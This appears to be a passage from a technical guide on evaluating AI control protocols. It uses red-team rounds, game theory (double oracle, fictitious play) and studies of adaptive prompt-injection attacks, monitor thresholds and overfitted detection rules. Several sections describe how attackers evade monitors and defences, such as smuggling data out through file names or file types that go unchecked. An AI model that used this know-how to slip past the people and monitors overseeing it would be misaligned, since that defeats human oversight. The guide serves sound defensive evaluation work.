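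*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) considers a leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see her strategy. In its main example, her payoff is about 9.1 if he certainly can and 0.5 if he certainly can't. Even a 1% chance that he can't see it changes how she should play. She has to choose at random between two mixed strategies, because if she always chose the same one, a follower who couldn't see her choice would predict it, and she would then gain by switching to the other. A blue team that relied on such calculations would need to know how likely the model is to have read the protocol. Avoiding that need is another reason to make lowering the safety score the red team's only aim.

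### The cost of assuming too much

The main drawback of assuming an overly strong opponent is lost usefulness. Suppose a light protocol stops 96% of attacks by a red team that hasn't read its code and 84% by one that has. An honest agent under this protocol gets 92% as much work done as it would without safeguards. A heavy protocol stops 97% of attacks by the first team and 95% by the second, but the agent gets only 75% as much done. A company that wants to stop at least 90% of attacks will choose the heavy protocol if it assumes that the agent can read the code. If the agent can't, the company has given up 17 percentage points of usefulness to stop one additional percentage point of attacks. But if the company chooses the light protocol and the agent finds the code, the protocol will stop only 84% of attacks.

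An organiser with enough resources should test both levels of access and report a score for each. The company can then see how much it would gain by moving the code out of the agent's reach. If the company moves the code, the red team should try to find it before anyone relies on the higher score.

Experiments with people suggest that a defender can do worse by planning for a perfect opponent. *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports on 218 people who played 2,960 security games under four conditions that differed in what the players could observe. A strategy that allowed for human errors earned the defender significantly more than existing methods did. This is a reason to describe a score against a perfectly informed red team as a cautious estimate, but not a good reason to design a protocol around a model's expected mistakes, since a more capable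 model may not make them.

Defenders also make mistakes. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* found that earlier security strategies performed poorly when defenders didn't carry them out exactly or attackers observed them imperfectly. If a protocol calls for reviewers to read ten logs a day but they usually read seven, the organiser should test it with seven.

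### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on how much a red team's effort matters comes from Nasr and colleagues, who re-examined 12 defences in October 2025 and later published the paper at USENIX Security 2026. For each defence, they chose the attack method of theirs that they expected to work best, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
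|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions to the model | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% against one, about 90% or more against the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% against one; the attacks got past the other in every case |

One of the defences trained on known attacks let through only 2% of attacks on a fixed test set, but the adaptive search got through 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not protect a model against new ones.

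The defences that relied on a secret directly test Kerckhoffs's principle. One of them runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. Attackers who knew its full design succeeded 95% of the time, and those who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time.

The headline figure of more than 90% depends partly on the underlying model. Automated search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time against the seven defences that the researchers tried on GPT-5 Mini, though they believe a larger budget would have raised those rates. A standard fixed attack was uninformative on GPT-5 Mini because it failed every time, both against each of the seven defences and against the model with no added defence. Adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against that undefended model. A blue team using only the fixed attack would have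 given the undefended model the same perfect score as all seven defences.

#### People and automated search

More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming competition for the same study, with $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counts as broken if any participant succeeded, and sometimes hundreds tried, while the search was run only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence for using many attackers, but not for the view that a typical person beats a program.

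People mattered much less in earlier research on image classifiers. From about 2013, researchers studied tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and algorithms that needed little computation found these changes far better than people could. Researchers proposed hundreds of defences, and stronger attacks later defeated most of them. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers then applied the same methods to language models, where automated attacks were slower and less reliable, and they often tested defences with old attacks or small computing budgets.

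#### How far this applies to control

The 12 defences mostly try to detect hostile instructions or stop a model from following them. A control protocol also restricts what an agent can do. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most test scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

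*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move towards enforcing security outside the model, with fixed rules that govern its actions. Several such systems reportedly stop almost all attacks on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks. These systems are closer to control protocols than the 12 defences are, so the fact that those defences failed 90% of the time is not enough reason to expect the same of a control protocol. But AgentDojo comes only with fixed attacks, and many of the 12 defences had also reportedly achieved near-zero attack success rates against fixed attacks.

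### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a benchmark that measures what happens when an attacker can keep trying. It used three AI models as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker tries to make the defender break a rule, for instance by revealing a password or approving a paper that should be rejected. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

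On the first attempt, the attackers succeeded in between 0% and 1% of 945 contests, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%. The combined rate was 0.3% after one attempt, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, so it was still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract on the conference website gives somewhat different figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

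More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.3% chance each would produce at least one success about 5% of the time. That is less than half of 11.4%, but the 0.3% figure is imprecise because only three first attempts succeeded.

Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison in three scenarios, with 15 attempts in every contest. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the defender may have approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference. An organiser who reports the number of attempts should also report what the red team learned after each one.

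In another set of contests, giving the defender a memory of earlier attempts cut the attackers' wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. In both cases, the attackers' instructions were written for a defender without memory. When the instructions accurately described the defender's memory, the attackers won only 8 of 54. An automated red team may use better information badly, even though in theory it could ignore the information and do no worse, so the organiser should try several versions of the instructions and report the strongest result.

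### Checking the red team's strength

#### Matched budgets

When an organiser compares two protocols, the red team should have the same access, working hours, computing power and number of attempts against each. Otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in effort. The number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort when people and programs both attack, because a program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs to think of one. The organiser should also record hours and costs.

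It also helps to report the success rate at several budgets, as Jain and colleagues did. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, a larger one would probably have produced more successful attacks. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because there may be successful attacks that the search can't find. The automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people found successful attacks in scenarios where it had found none.

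#### Several independent teams

Attackers can differ greatly in how often they succeed. In one scenario from the ICML benchmark, attackers tried to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a paper with poor reviews. Another copy of Gemini won 15 of 20 contests, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 and GPT-5.4 won none. An organiser who used only GPT-5.4 would have reported that the defender resisted every attack. Skill in using a model matters too. When competitors built their own attack programs around the same model, their success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points.

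Jain and colleagues also report that three attacking models together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, with three times the budget. This probably exaggerates the value of variety, because any two attacks with different wording count as distinct, so the combined total is the sum of the three separate totals. A count of broken scenarios, based on the paper's full results, shows a smaller gain. The best single attacker broke 7 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini. All three together broke 7, 9 and 12.

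To test whether variety itself helps, an organiser could give one team the whole budget and three other teams a third of that amount each. The teams shouldn't share ideas until they have finished, and they should differ in background and tools. Three teams that use the same attacking model may all miss the same attack, or all fail to produce it because the model refuses to write it.

Replaying old attacks is not a good substitute for using another red team. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences and found that they worked again 67% of the time against the same defender, but only 12% of the time against a different one.

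#### Protocols with a known weakness

The most direct check on a red team is to give it a protocol it ought to beat. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, applied this idea to 13 published defences for image classifiers. They altered each defended classifier so that a successful attack was certain to exist for every test image, then ran the attack the defence's designers had used. In 11 cases that attack failed the test, so its failure against the original defence had been poor evidence of safety. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

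A control organiser could similarly make ten copies of the protocol and plant a different weakness in each, such as a file type the monitor doesn't check. Someone outside the red team should first confirm that each weakness can lead to the harm being tested. The red team then attacks the weakened copies and the real protocol in random order, with the same access and budget for each, and without knowing which is which.

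The weaknesses must be hard enough to find. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by also trying random changes to each image. If these had succeeded nearly every time, passing the test would have meant little. An organiser can make the same check by running a simple, unadapted attack on the weakened copies.

Some weaknesses should require the red team to deal with the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an attack could pass a simple version of their test while ignoring the program meant to detect it, so they added a reversed test in which the attacker had to get detected on purpose. A control red team could try to predict which of its actions the monitor will flag. If its predictions are no better than chance, it doesn't yet understand the monitor.

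A red team that finds nine of the ten planted weaknesses may still miss a real one, since people tend to plant weaknesses they know how to look for. A team that finds only two needs more time, better tools or new members before its failure to break the real protocol is good evidence that the protocol is secure.

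## Running the rounds

When a red team breaks a frozen protocol, the blue team usually wants to repair it and try again. The organiser has to decide what each team should respond to in the next round. The blue team could prepare for the attack that just worked, for the average of all past attacks, or for the mixture of known attacks that is hardest to defend against. This choice can affect whether the protocol improves from round to round or keeps returning to where it started.

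Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose the blue team chooses among three protocols and the red team among three attacks, each set named rock, paper and scissors, and the blue team scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of this game is 0, and either team can guarantee that average only by choosing among its three options at random with equal probability.

### Patching the latest attack

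1. The red team finds the best attack against the current protocol.
2. The blue team replaces the protocol with the best response to that attack.
3. The next round starts with the new protocol.

If the blue team starts with rock, the red team plays paper, so the blue team switches to scissors. The red team answers with rock, the blue team with paper, the red team with scissors, and the blue team with rock. Each new blue protocol beats the attack it was made for but loses to the next one. After three rounds the blue team is back to its original protocol, and the cycle can continue forever. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that this kind of play can't settle in a game whose only equilibria are mixed, because each new strategy is a fixed choice.

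Real repairs often add a safeguard without removing another, so the old attack stays blocked. Cycling is more likely when safeguards compete for something limited. A team with one auditor can cover task B only by leaving task A, and a team that must keep usefulness above a minimum may relax one alarm to allow a stricter one elsewhere.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed a method in 1951, called fictitious play, in which each team responds to everything the other has done so far.

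1. The organiser counts how often each team has played each strategy.
2. The blue team finds the best response to the average of all past attacks, and the red team finds the best response to the average of all past protocols.
3. The organiser adds both choices to the counts and returns to step 2.

The method outputs the average, a mixed strategy that uses each protocol in proportion to its count. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

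Fictitious play can take many rounds to approach equilibrium. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact path in rock-paper-scissors when both teams break ties in the same way. Each team plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 36 rounds, each has played rock 8 times, paper 12 times and scissors 16 times. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320. Halving the distance from an equal three-way split takes four times as many rounds.

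In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Wang disproved this with a game of ten strategies per side, in which halving the error takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that it can be slower still. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds in one of their games, with 20 strategies per side, and about 256 times as many in another, with 76. They built these games to be difficult, but even the pace in rock-paper-scissors is far too slow for human teams that need weeks for each round. The average also weights a protocol that the blue team abandoned long ago as heavily as the newest one.

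### Double oracle

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003. It also keeps every past strategy but doesn't weight them equally. The method uses one oracle for each side, where an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response.

1. The organiser lists every protocol and attack found so far and measures the safety score of each pair.
2. A computer finds the equilibrium of this table, which consists of a mixture of known protocols and a mixture of known attacks.
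3. The red team searches all possible attacks, including unlisted ones, for the best response to the protocol mixture. The blue team searches all possible protocols for the best response to the attack mixture.
4. If neither team can improve its score, the process ends. Otherwise, the organiser adds the new strategies to the list and returns to step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both sides start with rock, this takes three rounds.

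| Round | Strategies each side has | Equilibrium of the table | Each side's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No improvement |

Each side reaches the one-third mixture after adding two strategies. Rock looked useless in round 2 because paper beats it, and a team that only patches the latest attack would have dropped it. Here it stayed on the list and became useful again once scissors appeared.

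Double oracle must end in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to games with infinitely many strategies, and it converged faster than fictitious play in several of the paper's examples.

As with the auditor's rota, the resulting mixture of protocols works only if the agent can't see which protocol was drawn for each run. A developer that can run only one fixed protocol can still use double oracle to find attacks, but the mixture's score may overstate how safe that protocol is.

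### The equilibrium gap

The equilibrium gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the amount that the two sides together could still gain by switching to best responses. If the blue team plays mixture b and the red team plays mixture r, then

L = min over r′ of S(b, r′),

H = max over b′ of S(b′, r),

gap = H − L.

L is the score that b guarantees, and H is the best score that any protocol could get against r. The blue team could gain H − S(b, r) by switching, and the red team could gain S(b, r) − L. These two gains add up to H − L.

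The value of the game also lies between L and H. No blue strategy can guarantee more than the value, so L can't be above it. By the minimax theorem, no red strategy can hold the blue team below the value, so H can't be below it. If the gap is zero, L and H both equal the value, and b and r form an equilibrium.

In the earlier example with one auditor and two tasks, suppose the blue team audits each task half the time and the red team attacks each half the time. The red team's best response is to attack task A, for an average loss of 5, so L is −5. The blue team's best response is to audit A every day, for an average loss of 2.5, so H is −2.5. The gap is 2.5, and the true value of −10/3 lies between the two bounds.

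The gap doesn't have to shrink every round. In the rock-paper-scissors table it is 2 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies in which the gap rises. Both sides start with strategy 1, and each could gain 1 by switching to strategy 2, so the gap is 2. Once both have added strategy 2, the equilibrium of the table is to play it every time. But each side could now gain 2 by switching to strategy 3, which isn't in the table yet, so the gap is 4.

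McAleer and colleagues avoid this by choosing, for each side, the mixture of known strategies that does best against every possible opponent, including ones not yet in the table. In the example, this mixture plays strategy 1 two-thirds of the time and strategy 2 one-third of the time, and the gap falls to 4/3. The gap can never rise, because each side's list of strategies only grows, so the old mixture remains available. However, the calculation needs a full search for opposing strategies while it is still choosing the mixture. A precaution that needs less computation is to go back to an earlier protocol if the red team, with the same budget, finds a more damaging attack against the new one.

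#### When the best responses are only approximate

The bracket holds only if both teams find true best responses. If the red team misses the best attack, the L that the organiser measures is too high, and it may even be above the value of the game. If the blue team misses the best protocol, the measured H is too low. Both errors make the gap look smaller. If the red team's attack falls short of the best one by x and the blue team's protocol falls short by y, then

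measured gap = true gap − x − y.

Suppose the blue team audits task A every day and the red team hasn't realised that task B can be attacked. The red team attacks A and causes no loss, so the measured L is 0. The blue team can't improve on a loss of 0, so H is also 0. The organiser measures a gap of 0 and concludes that the value of the game is 0, when it is −10/3. An attack on B would cause the company a loss of 5, so the true gap is 5.

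An organiser should therefore treat the measured gap as a lower bound on the true gap, before allowing for chance errors in the scores. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) splits the full gap into two parts, what the sides could gain with strategies they have already found and what they could gain with undiscovered ones. In double oracle the first part is always zero because the mixtures are the table's own equilibrium, so the whole gap comes from undiscovered strategies.

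*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used double oracle to plan inspections in games small enough for a computer to check every strategy, with up to 9,880 options per side. It accepted a solution only if the gap was small after a search on both sides. In games with 560 options per side, it also tested searching only for better attacks. This wrongly accepted solutions 36% of the time with one method of choosing the starting strategies and 9% of the time with another, because the defender had better options that the search didn't cover. In a control evaluation, the same mistake wouldn't make a protocol look safer than it is, but it could lead a developer to settle for a worse protocol than necessary.

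### Steady progress can be misleading

According to Zhang and Sandholm, double oracle often finds strong strategies in practice within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list in full. That is manageable for automated teams but still a lot of rounds for people. Zhang and Sandholm also proved that some games with short descriptions need exponentially many rounds.

Their main example is the bigger-number game. In a version with 16 strategies, each side secretly picks a number from 0 to 15. If the numbers are equal, the game is a draw. Otherwise the side with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other side, or 2 points if its number is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both sides to pick 15.

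If both sides start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and anything bigger wins only 1 point. Once both sides have added 1, the table's equilibrium is for both to play 1, and the best response to that is 2.

| Round | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
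| 16 | 15 | No improvement | 0 |

By round 8 the blue team has made seven successful repairs in a row and plays 7, which beats every number it has beaten before. The red team can still win 2 points by playing 8, so the protocol's worst-case score is the same as in round 1, even though a chart of known attacks stopped would show steady progress. Neither the score nor the gap can be used to tell how many rounds remain.

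The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of options in the game, which doubles with each added binary digit. Four digits give 16 options (the numbers from 0 to 15) and 20 digits give more than a million, though each added digit makes the rules only slightly longer. The expected number of rounds still doubles with each digit even if the starting numbers are random.

A red team could finish the 16-number game within three rounds by adding 15 to its list at the start. But 15 wins only 1 point against 0, so a team that submits only its highest-scoring attack would never submit it. An organiser can reduce this risk by asking the red team for a few attacks that differ greatly from the known ones, even if they currently score lower.

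### Three automated systems

Several research groups have built systems that improve attackers and defenders in turn. They wanted to produce better defences, not to evaluate control protocols, but their results show how such rounds go in practice. The three systems described here mostly have one side respond to the other's current version, and none calculates an equilibrium over all the attacks and defences found so far.

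#### RvB

*RvB* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) used AI agents for both teams and retrained neither. Only the system under attack changed. In one experiment, that system was a pharmacy web application with ten known vulnerabilities. In each round, the red team probed the application and wrote a report on how to reproduce what it had found. The blue team used the report and the source code to write a repair, then checked that the application still worked. By the fifth round, the defence success rate was 90%.

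In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60% of cases counted as defended only because the repair had broken the application. Without the check that the application still worked, an organiser would have counted only failed attacks and given those repairs full credit.

In the other experiment, the red team tried to get harmful answers past a filter, and the blue team added rules to the filter after each round. Over four rounds, the share of the latest attacks that the filter stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. Huang and colleagues also replayed attacks from earlier rounds against later filters. The newer filters did better against all of them, so the filter wasn't cycling, or improving against new attacks while getting worse against old ones. The final filter stopped 99% of prompts from JailbreakBench,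 a fixed public collection, but more than half of the red team's latest attacks still got through.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests so that a defender model will answer them. Training alternates between the two models, starting with the defender, and each stays fixed while the other trains. For one small open model, this cut the success rate of hostile prompts on a public test from 36.5% to 2.3%, and the model still answered harmless requests almost as often as before. Attack methods not used in training were more successful, and the best of them still worked about 55% of the time, down from 75%.

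Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, but further progress became increasingly difficult, which they interpret as the game approaching equilibrium. A stall in the attacker's training would produce the same results, and the 55% success rate suggests that strong attacks remained.

Training the attacker didn't improve every score. On one set of hostile prompts, a defender trained against a fixed attacker let through 12.7%, while the defender from the full method, which also trains the attacker, let through 19.8%. The full method's defender did refuse fewer harmless requests and follow instructions better.

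In each exchange, MAGIC's attacker moves first, and the defender reads the prompt before answering. Wen and colleagues therefore aim for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best answer to every prompt, including ones the attacker would never send. They prove that such a defender is always safe if every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal.

A blue team can't rely on this result, because it has to commit to a protocol before the red team plans its attack. A monitor may see each action before allowing it, but a harmful action can look just like an honest one, and the team has to set parameters such as audit probabilities before it sees any actions. The result also describes a perfect defender, whereas a trained model is a fixed strategy once training ends, and an attacker can search for prompts it answers badly.

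#### CoDeL

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) train AI agents to resist hostile instructions hidden in the text they read. In each round, a search program looks for attacks that work on the current defender, and the defender then trains on its failures. The researchers reward the defender for continuing its original task as well as for ignoring the attack, so it can't do well just by abandoning the task. On AgentDojo, the training reduced attack success against one model from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack from 63.2% to 77.9%.

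Yang and colleagues also ran the rounds with one side fixed.

| What changes between rounds | Attack success in the first round | Attack success in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender that faced a fixed set of attacks has the best final score in the table, but it was weaker in the main AgentDojo comparison. Attacks succeeded against it 9.7% of the time there, more than twice the rate for the defender that had trained against a changing attacker.

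The full system also did fairly well against attacks it hadn't trained on. AutoDojo and ASPI are two test suites that adapt their attacks to the defence under test. Their attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against CoDeL, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign, the strongest of the other defences tested. CoDeL's rates are about two and three times its rate on AgentDojo, even though both suites use AgentDojo's tasks and only the attacks were new. CoDeL also had the lowest attack success rate on LatentDojo, a set of 132 attacks, but this is weaker evidence because the same search program found both these attacks and the ones CoDeL trained on.

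### Keeping records between rounds

The organiser should keep every old attack in the test set, including those the current protocol stops, because they may work again against a later protocol. All of them should be rerun whenever the protocol changes. If an old attack starts working again, the blue team may be cycling. Jain and colleagues found that recorded attacks rarely worked against a different defender, so the organiser should also save the plan behind each attack and any program that produced the attack, and give the red team time to adapt it.

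Each round takes more runs as the archive grows, but the number stays manageable. If the table already has n protocols and n attacks, adding one of each creates 2n + 1 new pairs to test. With 20 of each and 50 runs per pair, that is 2,050 runs.

An archive can also save time in later evaluations. In the *CAP-DO* experiments, Wang and colleagues allowed double oracle only three rounds of additions in games with 4,060 options per side. It reached an acceptable gap in 0.7% of games when it started almost from scratch, 49% when it started with the options that had most often been useful in earlier games, and 88% when a trained program chose the starting options for each game. An organiser testing a similar protocol for a second company could start with the old attacks, as long as the red team still searches for new ones.

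Each protocol needs a version number and a saved copy that still runs. Without the old versions, the organiser can't fill in the table, use a mixture that includes them or return to one after a bad repair. Monitoring models hosted by another company need particular care, because that company may change or withdraw them between rounds. Each archive entry should record the protocol version the red team attacked and the number of attempts.

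The rules should also state which logs pass between the teams and when. A reasonable default is to give the blue team the full log of each successful attack after the organiser records the score, and to give the red team the new protocol and a list of changes at the start of its turn. The blue team needs enough detail to find the underlying weakness, but a detailed log also makes it easier to block one wording without fixing the weakness. RvB's blue team received the red team's report but also had to investigate the application itself.

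The organiser should record the date the blue team receives each log, because the attack in it counts as known from then on. Information can also pass between the teams by accident, for example if they share an office or an AI assistant with a common memory. The organiser should give each team separate accounts and storage, ask both to report any leak, and mark the affected attacks as known.

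## Detecting a protocol that only stops known attacks

A blue team that studies the log of every successful attack can end up with a protocol that stops everything in the archive and not much else. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a system does well on the examples its designers used and worse on new ones. In a control evaluation, it is the difference between a protocol's safety on known attacks and its safety on fresh attacks of equal strength:

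overfitting = S(known attacks) − S(fresh attacks).

If a protocol stops 90% of known attacks and 60% of equally strong new ones, it overfits by 30 percentage points. An attack counts as known even if the blue team saw only the protocol's score against it, because the team can tune the protocol to that score without reading the attack.

The fresh attacks need to be as strong as the known ones, because otherwise a drop in the share stopped may just mean that the red team has improved. The organiser can check this by running both sets of attacks against a simple reference protocol that neither team has worked on. The invented figures below show the share of attacks stopped.

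| Situation | Reference protocol, known attacks | Reference protocol, fresh attacks | Repaired protocol, known attacks | Repaired protocol, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 50% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Harder fresh attacks | 50% | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Weak red team | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The repaired protocol has the same scores in the top two rows. When the fresh attacks are harder, however, the repairs have raised safety by 40 points on both sets, so they work well beyond the attacks the blue team knew. A weak red team makes a protocol look safer than it is without creating a gap between the scores on the two sets. It can also hide overfitting, because easy fresh attacks fail even when the repairs don't generalize.

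An earlier version of the same protocol is a poor reference. The red team designed the old attacks to beat that version, so they will look stronger against it than they are.

### How overfitting arises

The most obvious reason a protocol stops only known attacks is that it relies on a rule written for one attack. If the red team smuggles out data in a file with an odd name and the blue team blocks that name, the red team can choose another.

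Thresholds tuned to known attacks are harder to spot. Suppose the monitor gives every known attack a suspicion score of at least 0.62. The blue team sets the alarm at 0.6, which catches all of them and causes few false alarms, but a new attack could score lower. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three published prompt-injection detectors so that about 1% of the harmless text in one dataset would raise an alarm, then kept the thresholds fixed on other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. They also gave the missed attacks an average probability of about 1% or less of being attacks, so slightly lower thresholds would have caught few of them. Biswas tuned the thresholds on harmless text, so his results don't show how much worse tuning on attacks would be.

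Training a monitor or model on known attacks can teach it to recognise their surface features. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a neutral technical word of similar length had no such effect. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, one trained model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 4% of the second questions. Attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, and the trained model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as suspicious.

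A blue team can also overfit without looking at any attack, by testing many protocols on one set of attacks and keeping the best.

### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose a blue team prepares twenty equally good protocols. Each would stop 80% of all the attacks that the red team might write, and the organiser scores each on 100 attacks. Luck will push some scores above 80% and others below. The standard error, which is the typical size of these chance errors, is

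√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring protocol should therefore score about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%. It will stop only 80% of fresh attacks, so the overfitting is 7.5 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof that the highest score among two or more equally good candidates is too high on average whenever chance affects the scores. The highest score is below a given level only if every score is, which is less likely than one particular score being below it.

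*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists the average maximum for different numbers of candidates. For protocols that each stop 80% of attacks, its figures imply the following biases, in percentage points.

| Number of protocols | 100 attacks | 400 attacks | 1,600 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
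| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Using four times as many attacks halves the bias. Testing ten times as many protocols, 50 instead of 5, slightly less than doubles it.

These figures are probably too high for twenty variants of one protocol tested on the same attacks. Similar protocols tend to fail on the same attacks, so an easy set raises all their scores together and luck contributes less to the winner's lead. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight ways of running a language model, with a budget of 64 test questions. On one benchmark, giving each candidate its own eight questions overstated the winner's accuracy by 18.9 points, compared with 3.1 points when all of them got the same 64. Part of that improvement comes from having more questions per candidate. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, measured a bias of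 0.27 points, while a simple formula put the upper limit at 1.30. It attributes much of the difference to shared test data, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

#### When some protocols really are better

Real protocols differ in quality, so the winner's score usually reflects both luck and merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two. Suppose the true safety of the twenty protocols varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same size as the chance errors. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and the winner should score about 10.6 points above the average. Half of that lead reflects a real difference in safety, so the blue team was right to choose this protocol, but its score overstates its safety by the other half, about 5.3 points.

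The same paper shows that a team that tests one change at a time and keeps those that raise the score can accept changes that lower safety. If a change lowers safety by 4 points and the test measures changes with a standard error of 4 points, the change will appear to help about 16% of the time. When it does, the average error is about 6.1 points, so the team sees an average gain of about 2 points and keeps the change. A blue team that tries dozens of small repairs will probably accept several harmful ones this way.

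The remedy is to choose the protocol on one set of attacks and score it on another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) used this approach to test a statistical correction for rankings of language models. It split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picked the top-ranked models on one half and scored them on the other. A blue team that repeatedly uses the second set of attacks will eventually overfit to that set too.

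### Rules that stopped some families of attack

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of narrow repairs. It describes software that inspects text before an AI agent reads it. When an attack gets through, an AI program tries to write a new detection rule. The researchers tested the software on 200 prompt injections from nine families and let the program learn from half of the injections.

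Before the program wrote any rules, 77.0% to 79.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. The program wrote 24 rules, and a filter removed 20 as too broad. The remaining four cut attack success to 38.5% for one agent and 39.5% for the other two, but almost all of the improvement came from three families.

| Families | Number of attacks | Success before new rules | Success after new rules |
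|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 75 | 96% to 100% | 0% to 4% |
| Four | 85 | 83% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Two | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The two families in the bottom row failed even without a defence, so they can't be used to judge the rules. Of the 75 attacks in the top row, the program could not learn from 38, and the rules still stopped nearly all of those. So the rules worked on new attacks from the same three families but barely worked on four others. An organiser who reports a score on fresh attacks should say whether they are new examples of old families or come from new families, because here only a score on new families would have suggested overfitting, and a lot of it.

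A separate experiment introduced the attack families one at a time. To be accepted, a rule had to match every attack it was written from. The program accepted a rule for one family, but the software still detected only 1 of 13 other attacks in that family, the same number as before.

Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent this, for example by giving the rule-writing program a summary of each attack instead of its full text. However, the limit on false alarms encouraged narrow rules, because broad rules are more likely to block honest work. Any blue team that must keep its protocol useful will have the same incentive.

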